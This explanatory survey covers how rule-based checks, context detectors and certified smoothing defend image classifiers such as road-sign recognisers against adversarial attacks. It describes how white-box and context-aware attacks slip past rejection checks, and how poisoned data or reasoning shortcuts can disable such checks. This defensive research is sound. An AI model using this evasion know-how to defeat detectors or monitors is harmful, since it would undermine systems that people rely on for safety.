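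The penalty is most useful when labels are scarce, because it needs no labels and fully labelled data already reflect the rules. Xu and colleagues used the rule that every image belongs to exactly one class. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, plus many unlabelled ones, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With every image labelled, it raised accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.4%. A rival method that only rewards confident answers reached 96.3% with 100 labels, so most of the gain did not depend on the logic. All these accuracies were measured on clean images, so they don't show whether the penalty helps against attacks.

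### The attack experiments of 2022

Melacci and colleagues tested the penalty under attack on three collections of photographs, in which each image could carry several labels.

- ANIMALS has seven main classes, such as zebra and albatross, and 26 properties, such as hooves or black stripes. Its rules include "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird", which is true of these seven species but not of insects.
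- CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes in 20 broad groups. Its rules mostly link the two levels, so a beaver must be an aquatic mammal.
- PASCAL-Part has 20 objects and 44 parts. One rule requires a motorbike to show a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle.

Only 30% of the training images had labels, and in two of the collections most of those labels were missing too. The team started from ResNet50, a widely used image network already trained on other photographs. In one version they trained only a new last layer, and in the other they also adjusted the last convolutional layer, which detects visual patterns.

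They then altered the test images, keeping each change within a fixed limit. In the black-box form of their own attack, the attacker built a substitute network and knew nothing about the rules. In the white-box form, the attacker had the real network and the rules, and searched for a wrong answer that also kept the penalty low. They also ran attacks from the standard collection AutoAttack, including the general attack APGD-CE and its targeted variant APGD-T. None of the AutoAttack attacks took account of the rules.

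The table shows accuracy on the main classes for the version with more trained layers. The last column shows accuracy with an added check that rejects any image whose penalty is too high. A rejected image counts as correct if it had been attacked and as an error if it was clean.

| Images and attack | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, clean | 98.6% | 99.1% | 93.2% |
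| ANIMALS, black-box, team's attack | 51.2% | 76.7% | 98.3% |
| ANIMALS, white-box, APGD-CE | 21.9% | 51.1% | 66.6% |
| ANIMALS, white-box, APGD-T | 12.9% | 18.0% | 97.3% |
| ANIMALS, white-box, team's attack using the rules | 25.6% | 31.7% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 59.4% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, black-box, team's attack | 48.4% | 51.6% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, white-box, team's attack using the rules | 29.0% | 31.4% | 37.6% |

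The penalty alone did little against a well-informed attacker. On ANIMALS, APGD-T still cut accuracy to 18%. When the team trained only the last layer, accuracy on ANIMALS under the rule-aware attack was 25.0% with or without the penalty. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the rules could change little.

Rejection accounts for most of the improvement, and those figures are probably too favourable. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that APGD searches for adversarial examples more effectively than their own attack, but only their attack used the rules. An attacker who combined APGD's search with the rules would probably do better than either attack.

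The team also compared their method with neural rejection, which uses no domain knowledge and rejects images unlike those seen in training. The two kinds of rejection performed about equally well on average without the penalty in training, but rejection by rules was usually better with it. One exception was ANIMALS with only the last layer trained, where neural rejection scored 58.5% under the APGD-CE attack and the rule-based system scored 47.8%.

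These results are several years old and come from one kind of network. Corallo and colleagues ran backdoor experiments in 2026, but on DeepProbLog, which still applies its rules after training. They found that the rules made some targets impossible, which does not carry over to a penalty. If poisoned labels contradict a rule, the penalty only competes with them, and λ affects which has more influence. Corallo and colleagues also caution that most evidence for the robustness of neuro-symbolic systems concerns random noise and natural changes in the data, whereas an attacker searches for weaknesses.

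### Why the penalty may not hold under attack

A low average penalty on the training images, like a low average error, does not limit the penalty on an image an attacker chooses. Even on clean test images from ANIMALS, the penalty fell only from 0.375 to 0.090, so the network's outputs still broke some rules. A guarantee requires a restriction on the model itself, as in malware detectors whose maliciousness score cannot fall when a program gains features.

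This weakness is also why the rules can help after training. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a motorbike until the network reports a cat. If the attack leaves the "vehicle" output high and the "animal" output low, the answer breaks the rule that cats are animals, and the penalty rises sharply. Melacci and colleagues calculate the penalty for each new image and reject those above a threshold, which they set to reject about 10% of clean validation images.

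In one example, a black-box attack made the system classify an image of an albatross as an ostrich. The penalty rose above the threshold, and the system rejected the image. The white-box attack caused the same misclassification, and the penalty rose at first, but the attack kept adjusting the image until the penalty dropped below the threshold and the system accepted the image.

Training with the penalty can also undermine the later check, because it makes related outputs change together. On CIFAR-100, Melacci and colleagues found that the network often assigned an attacked image both a wrong class and the broad group that matched it. For example, an attack that changes "beaver" to "shark" may also change "aquatic mammal" to "fish", leaving no contradiction to detect. On PASCAL-Part, rejection worked better on networks trained without the penalty, which the team attributes to the difficulty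 of recognising small parts.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy every rule and answer every training question correctly even if it has learned the wrong meanings for the concepts in those rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this failure a reasoning shortcut and defines it as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

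*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. The training labels give only the answer, "same" or "different". If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, equal digits stay equal and different digits stay different, so it gets every answer right even though it misreads every digit. More examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

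Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by listing every way of mapping the true concepts to the concepts the network outputs, keeping the mappings that give the right answer for every training example, and subtracting one for the correct mapping. If the network reads each digit separately, only the correct mapping and the swap remain, so there is one shortcut. If it reads the whole picture at once, it can output either of two digit pairs for each of the four possible pictures and still answer correctly. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts.

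Gaps in the training data create more ways for a network to satisfy a rule while misreading its inputs. If a network learns addition only from pictures of a 2 and a 3 labeled with their sum, 5, it could equally well read the digits as 1 and 4, or as 0 and 5.

Such mistakes become dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. In Marconato and colleagues' driving example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights always stops when it should. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive at pedestrians.

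A shortcut can also disable a defence. Suppose engineers train a stop-sign classifier with an extra octagon output but have no labels for shape. The network can reduce the penalty to zero by copying its stop-sign output into the octagon output, or by reporting an octagon on every image. A later check of the octagon rule would then never catch a false stop sign, because the network would report an octagon whenever it reported a stop sign. Corallo and colleagues also note that an attacker could in theory use shortcuts to corrupt a system's reasoning while its answers still appear to follow the rules.

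### How common shortcuts are, and what it costs to remove them

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the training data, the loss and the network's design. They tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and the fuzzy-logic method Logic Tensor Networks on four datasets. Shortcuts arose even with large, unbiased training sets. Because the rules are the main cause, switching between these methods does not remove the problem.

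Bortolotti and colleagues built a benchmark suite, RSBench, to study the problem. It contains eight tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving, and a program that counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model. They concluded that learning good concepts was far from solved for both ordinary and neuro-symbolic networks. A shortcut does not lower accuracy on data resembling the training set, so a normal accuracy test can't find it.

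*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that the learned concepts can be poor on two of these tasks. It uses the F1 score, which combines what share of a concept's cases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. DeepProbLog scored 4% for recognising digits in an addition task that used only all-even or all-odd pairs, and 25% for recognising the shapes and colours in a pattern puzzle.

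The swapped digits show what the main remedies do and what they cost.

| Remedy | Cost | Effect on the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Label some of the concepts | Someone must label digits as well as answers | A single labelled 0 contradicts it |
| Train on a second task with the same concepts | Answers for the second task | Asking "are both digits 1?" exposes it |
| Make the network redraw the picture from its concepts | No labels, but more computation | None, because the swapped names still tell 0 from 1 |
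| Make the network read each digit separately | No labels, but the objects must be separable | It survives, though the other 14 shortcuts disappear |

Redrawing does help when a network merges two concepts. A network that called pedestrians red lights could not tell which of them to draw.

Engineers can also add rules or training examples that leave less room for false readings. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses sums such as 0 + 2 = 2. Once the network reads the 0 correctly, only one reading of the 2 gives the right sum. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) developed an algorithm that checks whether the rules allow only the intended concepts and, if not, adds constraints until they do. They also proved that the check belongs to a class of problems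 that no known method solves quickly in every case, so it may be too slow for a large set of rules. Adding rules or examples requires no concept labels, but it takes experts' time, and there may be no true rule that excludes the shortcut.

Bortolotti and colleagues consider concept labels the only general and certain remedy, but labelling can take as much work as it did for the *ROAD-R* videos. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off. The most effective remedies need costly human labels, while easier ones, such as discouraging the network from becoming overconfident in its concepts, are not guaranteed to work.

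The amount of labelling needed may be falling. *Right for the Right Reasons* raised the two DeepProbLog scores from 4% to 96% and from 25% to 94% with one labelled example per concept. It also changed the network to compare each input with typical examples, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. Its theory assumes that examples of one concept lie close together in the network's internal representation, which is more likely for handwritten digits than for pedestrians in traffic.

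### Choosing the weight

The best value of λ depends on the task. Melacci and colleagues tried eight values from 0.01 to 100 and chose the one that performed best on held-out clean data. For the networks in the attack table, this was 0.01 for ANIMALS and 3 for CIFAR-100, a 300-fold difference. They also trained networks with a deliberately high λ, adjusting only the last layer. The clean scores below are for the main classes, measured as F1 on PASCAL-Part and accuracy on CIFAR-100.

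| Dataset | λ | Remaining penalty on clean test images | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 0 | 2.73 | 73.8% |
| PASCAL-Part | 0.1 | 1.74 | 75.9% |
| PASCAL-Part | 1 | 0.74 | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 1.44 | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 1.04 | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.73 | 52.8% |

If λ is too low, the network breaks the rules on held-out data almost as often as it did without the penalty. If λ is too high, it breaks fewer rules but gets more answers wrong.

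The stop-sign example shows how a high weight causes errors. Suppose the label is "stop sign", the outputs are again 0.9 for stop sign and 0.2 for octagon, and the ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss pushes the stop-sign output up with a force of 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, while the product penalty pushes it down with a force of λ × (1 − 0.2), or 0.8λ. When λ is above about 1.4, the penalty is stronger, and training lowers the correct stop-sign output until the octagon output improves. The penalty can then fall because the network is reporting fewer stop signs, so engineers should track how often it still reports each class that a rule restricts.

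A higher weight also increases the damage from a false rule. When Melacci and colleagues altered or added four rules to make the ANIMALS knowledge partly false, training on it reduced accuracy. Rejection still helped, and worked better on a network that had not learned from the false rules.

The penalty weight λ that gives the best clean accuracy may not give the best security. On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 3 to 10 in the last-layer network increased accuracy under the team's black-box attack from 32.3% to 35.5%, but reduced it under the rule-aware white-box attack from 27.4% to 27.1%. A defender should compare weights under an adaptive attack on held-out data. A defender should also keep a small set of concept labels to check for shortcuts, because a shortcut that satisfies every rule has zero penalty at any λ.

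## Checking predictions against rules at run time

A network trained with a rule penalty can still break the rules under attack, so engineers can also check its answers at run time. Melacci and colleagues' rejection step does this, but it can only accept or refuse an answer. The Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP), which Gürel and colleagues built around the stop-sign example, can also replace the answer.

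### How KEMLP reaches an answer

For example, the main model directly predicts whether a picture shows a stop sign, and two types of rules connect the auxiliary models' outputs to the same question.

A permissive rule uses evidence that is sufficient for an answer, for example "if the sign has the digits 50, it is a 50 speed limit". A preventive rule uses evidence that is necessary for an answer, for example "if it is a 50 speed limit, it has a round red border". Other signs also have that border, so it is not sufficient. An octagonal shape is both necessary and sufficient for a stop sign, so it can be used in both types of rule.

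A preventive rule affects the result only when its detector finds nothing. If the octagon detector finds no octagon, "stop sign" breaks the rule. If it finds one, both "stop sign" and "not a stop sign" are consistent with the rule. A permissive rule affects the result only when its detector finds something.

KEMLP gives each possible answer a score:

score = bias + weight of the main model, if the answer agrees with it + weights of all the rules that the answer satisfies

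The bias allows for some answers being more common than others. KEMLP then turns the two scores into a probability:

P(stop sign) = e^score(stop sign) / (e^score(stop sign) + e^score(not a stop sign))

Suppose the biases are equal, the main model's stop-sign prediction has weight 1, and the octagon detector, whose preventive rule has weight 2, finds no octagon.

| Evidence | Score for "stop sign" | Score for "not a stop sign" |
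|---|---|---|
| Main model reports a stop sign | 1 | 0 |
| Detector finds no octagon | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

The probability of a stop sign is e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.27, so KEMLP overrides the main model's prediction. If the detector had found an octagon, both totals would have included the rule's weight of 2, and the probability would have been 0.73, the same as for the main model alone. Raising the rule's weight from 2 to 5 would lower the probability from 0.27 to 0.02, which is close to the effect of a hard rule.

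By the same arithmetic, an attacker who fools only the octagon detector can make KEMLP reject a stop sign that the main model recognised correctly. Any detector strong enough to overrule the main model is therefore a new target. Adding a detector for the word "STOP", with a permissive rule of weight 2, removes this weakness. On a real stop sign, fooling any one of the three models now leaves the probability at 0.73, and the attacker has to fool two to bring it to 0.27.

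### Learning the weights

KEMLP learns its weights from labelled examples, choosing those that make the correct answers most probable. How much weight a detector deserves depends on two rates. For a permissive detector, the truth rate α is how often it finds its evidence when the answer is yes, and the false rate ε is how often it finds that evidence when the answer is no. For a preventive detector, α is how often it finds nothing when the answer is no, and ε is how often it finds nothing when the answer is yes. Gürel and colleagues prove that the best weight is at least:

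ln [α(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − α))]

Here α is the lower of the detector's truth rates on clean and attacked images, and ε is the higher of its false rates. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the weight should be at least ln 16, or about 2.8. If an attack could push both rates to 0.5, the minimum would be 0. The minimum weight therefore depends on how accurate the detector remains under attack, which a team has to measure or guess.

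The team found that training on clean images gave nearly all the weight to the main model, because it was almost never wrong on them. To simulate attacked images, they randomly flipped the main model's output in a share of the training examples and left the auxiliary outputs unchanged. The learned weights are therefore suited to defending against attacks that fool only the main model.

That share represents how common the team expects attacks to be. They tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and reported the best results, using different values for different groups of attacks. A defender has to choose the value before knowing which attack will come, so the reported figures are somewhat favourable to KEMLP. With the share fixed at one half, KEMLP still did better than the unaided models across the 46 attacks and image faults they tried.

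### What more detectors add

Gürel and colleagues also ask how accuracy grows with the number of detectors. Their measure is weighted robust accuracy, the average over clean and attacked inputs. For n permissive and n preventive detectors, they give a lower bound:

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.51 for n = 1 and 0.97 for n = 5. The bound rests on several simplifying assumptions:

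- Every detector has the same truth rate and the same false rate, on clean and attacked images alike.
- Both answers are equally common.
- The main model is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, so it ends up with a weight of 0.
- Once the true answer is given, each detector's errors are independent of the others'.

Assuming equal rates on clean and attacked images means assuming that the attack never affects the auxiliary detectors, which is a large part of what a defender would want to show.

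The published proof also contains an error, because it calculates how much the result can vary as if there were n votes instead of 2n. Correcting this halves the exponent, so the bound becomes 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²), which gives 0.30 for n = 1 and 0.83 for n = 5. For strong detectors the error matters little, because both bounds are below the actual accuracy. Counting the votes directly, with ties settled by a coin toss, gives 80% for n = 1 and 98% for n = 5. For weak detectors, the published bound is too high. With α = 0.6, ε = 0.4 and 100 detectors of each type, it implies at most about 3 errors in 10,000, but a direct count gives about 17 even if every tie is settled correctly. The general conclusion still holds, because accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

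Combining detectors improves accuracy only to the extent that they fail independently. Ten detectors that are each right 80% of the time reach 98% together if their errors are independent. If they all fail on the same images, accuracy stays at 80% however many detectors the team adds. If one change to the picture fools all ten detectors on a tenth of the images, accuracy can't exceed 90%. Shared errors may rarely happen by chance, but an attacker searches for changes that cause them.

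Training data can also produce shared errors. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that in ordinary photographs, the octagonal sign is also the only one with the word "STOP" on it, so a network can't learn to tell the shape from the lettering. An "octagon detector" and a "lettering detector" might then both respond to the same few letters. To fix this, they generated 7,227 images that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

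Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees KEMLP outperforms the main model. If attackers alter half of the images, the main model fails on all of those, and the detectors have rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the condition holds only with at least 11 detectors of each type, or 8 under a tighter version in the proof. The experiments used only one rule of each type per sign, so their results are empirical and the theorem does not guarantee them. The later *CARE* (2022) aims to prove that a whole system of this kind is robust, which requires other methods.

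### The road-sign experiments

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 of the 43 types of sign in GTSRB, a collection of German road-sign photographs. Writing rules and building detectors for all 43 would have taken too much engineering, so they chose types that were common and looked different from one another. They trained on 14,880 images and tested on 3,888, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

Each type of sign had one preventive rule, based on its border. Six types, including stop and yield, had borders unique in the set, so their permissive rules also used the border. The other six needed a permissive rule about what was inside the border. For example, the three speed limit signs had the same border shape, so their permissive rules used detectors for the digits 20, 50 and 120.

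The complete pipeline had a main model and 18 auxiliary models. Before the auxiliary models processed an image, a traditional program called GrabCut separated the sign from its background. The border detectors then received only the border pixels, and the content detectors received an outline of the symbol. The team penalised false positives more heavily in permissive detectors and false negatives more heavily in preventive detectors.

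The table gives accuracy for the standard network alone and with KEMLP. The size of a pixel attack is the largest change it may make to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Test | Network alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.38% | 98.28% |
| Pixel attack on the network, size 4 | 67.31% | 85.39% |
| Pixel attack on the network, size 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| Pixel attack on the network, size 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% |
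| Black-box pixel attack on the whole pipeline, size 8 | 60.52% | 76.18% |
| Simulated fog, no attacker | 76.23% | 78.14% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5% | 87.5% |

Against the pixel attack of size 8, KEMLP gains 28.63 percentage points on attacked images and loses 1.10 on clean ones. It is therefore the better choice by the weighted average if attackers alter more than about 3.7% of the images.

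The sticker result is the most striking but has the weakest support. The team digitally added stickers to 40 pictures of American stop signs, copying a design that Eykholt and colleagues had used on real signs in 2018. The network alone got 2 of the 40 right, and KEMLP got 35. Stop signs suit the method unusually well because their shape alone identifies them. A different training method also produced a similar result, even without rules. A network trained on pictures with small rectangles blocked out scored 90% on the same images, and 100% when rules were added.

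Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, also did well against pixel attacks. A network trained this way against attacks of size 8 had 71.76% accuracy under those attacks, the same as the standard network with KEMLP, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 93.72%. Adding KEMLP raised its accuracy to 81.58% under attack and 96.79% on clean images. This comparison favours KEMLP, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained defence but only to one of KEMLP's 19 models.

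### What the attacks did not cover

The white-box attacks in these experiments targeted only the main model. Such an attack requires calculating how each small change to the picture would affect the answer, which some steps in the auxiliary models, such as GrabCut, don't allow. The team therefore attacked the whole pipeline as a black box. They ran training images through KEMLP, trained a single substitute network to imitate its answers, computed adversarial examples against the substitute and gave those to the real pipeline.

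At size 8, KEMLP still led the network alone by almost 16 points. But for a network adversarially trained at size 16 and attacked at size 32, adding the rules reduced accuracy from 70.09% to 68.44%. Gürel and colleagues argue that the generally similar results in white-box and black-box tests show that the robustness doesn't come merely from steps that block the attacker's calculation. Their argument is reasonable but limited, because the substitute had the same design as the main model and no separate border or digit detectors, so the attack wasn't designed to fool those detectors as well. An adaptive attacker with access to all 19 models would try to fool them too, and KEMLP's accuracy could then be much lower.

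KEMLP removed 55% of the errors caused by the pixel attack of size 4 but only 8% of those that occurred in simulated fog, even though the network alone had fairly similar accuracy under the two conditions (67% and 76%). The likely reason is that the pixel attack was computed to confuse the main model, while fog hides the border and the symbol from every detector at once. The detectors also share two weaknesses. All of them depend on GrabCut finding the sign, and 17 of the 18 use the same network design as the main model.

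Later work on road signs has not always used adaptive attacks either. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a newer defence against shadows, projected light and printed patches, on all 43 types of German sign and 16 types of American sign. It reuses attack images computed against fixed models without adapting them to the defence.

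Testing a defence against new attacks can reveal drawbacks that its own evaluation missed. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested several existing defences against an attack that changes a sign's whole appearance in a natural-looking way. NutNet seemed to reduce the attack's success somewhat, but with it in place the system detected only 4% of unaltered signs. With NAPGuard, the system detected 97% of unaltered signs, but NAPGuard appeared to give the least protection. ContraNet checks for inconsistencies in meaning, and it missed some altered signs with text on them.

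A run-time rule can also be much simpler than KEMLP. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) proposes counting the separate shapes in a picture of a sign and raising an alarm if there are too many, since common signs contain few. In tests on 530 clean and 1,558 attacked images, some from a parked camera and some from a moving vehicle, the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped only a little. However, the rule is designed to stop the paper's own attack, which adds many shapes and edges, and would miss an attack that adds few.

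### Checking which objects appear together

KEMLP's rules concern the sign itself, but a system can also check a prediction against the sign's surroundings. Stop signs tend to stand near stop lines, zebra crossings and street nameplates, so a speed limit sign looks wrong to a person where a stop sign would be expected. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used this observation to build an attack detector.

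Their checker, SCEME, works with Faster R-CNN, a program that proposes regions of a picture that may contain an object and then classifies each one. SCEME connects every region to all the others and to the whole scene, and uses these connections to adjust each region's features. It stores each region's features together with a record of how the other regions influenced them, which the team calls the context profile.

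The team then trained an autoencoder for each category of object, using profiles from clean pictures. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, and it makes larger errors on profiles unlike those it was trained on. If Faster R-CNN labels a region "speed limit sign", SCEME gives the region's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs and marks the region as suspect if the rebuilding error is large.

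SCEME learns from photographs which objects belong together, instead of using rules written by people. Unlike the octagon rule, its rules therefore depend on the training data, and someone who poisoned the photographs could change them. The method also needs many examples. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, the team trained autoencoders for only the 11 categories with the most data.

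Li and colleagues measured how well SCEME separates attacked regions from clean ones. Their score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen attacked region as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. For pixel changes that made Faster R-CNN mistake one object for another, SCEME scored 0.938 on the PASCAL VOC dataset and 0.959 on COCO. A simpler check based on which categories occur together scored 0.675 and 0.605. A version of SCEME that used only the region's own features, without the record of influences, scored 0.866 and 0.901. Those features therefore account for most of SCEME's ability to detect attacks, although they already include some information about the region's surroundings.

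A separate test used 1,000 attacked stop signs, all of which Faster R-CNN had misclassified. With the alarm set so that 0.1% of clean regions triggered it, SCEME caught 54% of the attacks. At 1%, it caught 74%. Without the record of influences, it caught 33% and 64%, so context helped more at the lower false-alarm rate.

An attack on one object can also make SCEME flag another that nobody altered. In one picture, an attack caused a horse to be mislabeled, and the wrong label made SCEME flag the person beside it. The team reports that this was rare. Scenes with few objects provide less context, and in most of the tests detection improved as the number of objects rose.

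The attacker in these tests knew everything about Faster R-CNN but altered only one object and did not take SCEME into account. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), members of the same group at the University of California, Riverside, tested the check against an attacker who did. Attacks designed to fit the expected context fooled the object detector more than 85% of the time and passed the check more than 80% of the time in most cases.

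In *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, a survey of defences that use knowledge, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) still consider such checks a strong defence in practice. They argue that to succeed, an attacker must know the distribution of the target's data and what the defender counts as normal context, and that both are hard to find out. Normal context seems easier to find out than they suggest, since anyone who has seen a road knows roughly what stands at a junction.

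Studies of newer detectors sometimes consider informed attackers from the start. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector to protect models that match pictures with text. The detector compares the picture with a broad set of general descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. It remained useful against attacks absent from its training, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked.

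### When the surroundings mislead

Even with no attacker, unusual scenes are a problem for context checks. A common way to measure how strongly two objects go together is pointwise mutual information:

PMI = ln [P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))]

Suppose stop signs appear in 2% of pictures, zebra crossings in 5%, and both in 1%. If the two were independent, they would appear together in only 0.1% of pictures. The actual rate is 10 times that, and the natural log of 10 gives a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 2.3. A check built on such scores would tend to flag a real stop sign in a field and accept a false one at a zebra crossing.

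Experiments with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show both mistakes. These models learn from their training data which things usually go together. *ORIC* (2025) took 50 questions of the form "is this object in the picture?", kept the pictures and the right answers, and changed the object in each question to one for which the scene was misleading. The models had done well on the original questions but did poorly on the new ones. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) used PMI to choose objects that were absent but would have suited the scene. Models were less accurate on questions about these objects than on questions about random absent ones. The same tendency helps an attacker who picks a wrong answer that fits the scene.

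Written knowledge may reduce this dependence on the training pictures. Mumuni and Mumuni describe LOGICDEF, which lists the objects in a scene and how they relate, derives rules from the list, and adds facts from ConceptNet, a large public database of common-sense knowledge. In their example, a printed patch on a train makes a classifier report a cat, and LOGICDEF uses the surroundings to correct the error.

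They also describe ROCK, which relies on an object's parts and so does not need a typical scene. It divides the object into parts, scores each one and checks whether they fit together according to rules people wrote in advance. According to the survey, ROCK's developers reported much better robustness than conventional defences, with no loss of clean accuracy. Small or hidden parts would presumably cause problems, as they did for Melacci and colleagues on PASCAL-Part.

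### Correcting, rejecting or referring

Once a check has found a conflict, the system can correct the answer, reject it or refer it to a person.

KEMLP corrects predictions while the system keeps running, so nobody has to wait, which suits a moving car. But correction needs enough evidence to identify the right answer as well as to reject the wrong one. A missing octagon is evidence against "stop sign" but doesn't show which other sign is present, and KEMLP needed its border and digit detectors to identify it. A wrong correction also leaves no record unless the system logs the conflict. On clean images, KEMLP's corrections introduced slightly more errors than they fixed, which lowered accuracy by 1.10 points.

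The system should pass on the probability as well as the final answer, because the best action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the worked case, KEMLP gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.27, so its final answer is that there is no stop sign. But if missing a stop sign is ten times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 0.09, as it is here. The probability should be used with some caution, since it depends on the share of attacks that the team assumed in training.

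Rejection requires less knowledge, because the check only has to establish that something is wrong. However, it reduced accuracy on clean inputs in Melacci and colleagues' experiments, and it needs a safe fallback. A face-recognition door lock can keep the door shut and ask for a code, but if a car discards a suspect stop sign, an attacker who wanted to hide the sign has succeeded. An attacker may also trigger the check deliberately to make the system refuse legitimate inputs.

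Referral to a human reviewer suits adversarial images particularly well, because a change too small for a person to notice won't mislead the reviewer. Mumuni and Mumuni note that people who understand why a model reached its answer can decide which outputs to accept, reject or examine further. A broken rule supplies part of that explanation. A reviewer who reads "Stop sign reported, no octagon found" knows where to look, whereas a large reconstruction error from an autoencoder doesn't provide that guidance.

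Time and workload limit referral to human reviewers. A service might check 100,000 objects a day, 10 of them altered by an attacker, as accurately as SCEME checked stop signs. If 1% of clean objects triggered an alarm, reviewers would receive about 1,000 false alarms and 7 real attacks a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than eight hours, nearly all of it spent on clean objects, and people who see so few real attacks may stop looking carefully. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the work to less than an hour, but only 5 of the 10 attacks would reach a reviewer. An attacker could also flood the reviewers with crude alterations to hide a careful one among them.

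A service with time to spare can combine the three responses. For example, it can correct an answer when several independent detectors agree on a different one, refer the answer to a reviewer when they disagree, and take no action until the reviewer decides. A car has to act within a fraction of a second, so it needs a cautious default, such as slowing down, that is safe whether or not the sign is real.

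## Proving how far the combined system resists attack

The road-sign experiments measured accuracy only against the attacks the researchers tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the system's answer. Researchers call this guarantee certified robustness.

For images, the limit on an attacker's changes is usually a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.25 on a 32-by-32-pixel image lets an attacker change every value by about 1 step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or a single value by about 64 steps. A certificate's radius is the largest distance it covers.

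A certified answer can still be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the answer is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and certified at a given radius. The lack of a certificate doesn't show that an attack exists, because the proof method may be too weak to rule one out.

### Randomized smoothing

A large network is too complicated to check against every possible change to its input. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

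If an attacker alters the image slightly, every noisy copy shifts by the same amount. When the noise is large compared with the shift, the new set of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so only a limited share of the votes can change. *CARE* gives the standard formula for the radius:

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that receive the leading answer, and p_B is the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% would raise it to 1.16.

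More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the image harder to recognise. On AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 animal species, *CARE* reports that a network trained on noisy images had a clean accuracy of 84.0% with σ at 0.25 and 59.6% with σ at 1.

The number of copies also limits the radius, because the program can only estimate the true shares. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.2σ. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a product that relies on it has to keep running the vote once deployed.

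### Carrying the guarantees through the rules

A rule combines the outputs of several detectors, so a certificate for the whole system needs a limit on each of them. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, use smoothing to calculate how far an attack can move a detector's probability p. For a change of size C, the new probability lies between:

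Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ)

If a detector starts at 0.90 and the attacker's limit equals σ, the probability can fall to 0.61 or rise to 0.99.

Suppose a system reports a stop sign only if an octagon detector and a detector for the word "STOP" agree. For one image, the certified range is 0.60 to 0.95 for the octagon detector and 0.80 to 0.90 for the word detector. If the two are independent, the probability that both are positive is the product of their probabilities:

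- lowest value: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
- highest value: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

If the system needs at least 0.5 to report a stop sign, this image gets no certificate. Better training might raise the word detector's lower limit to 0.85, which would raise the joint lower limit to 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51, enough for a certificate.

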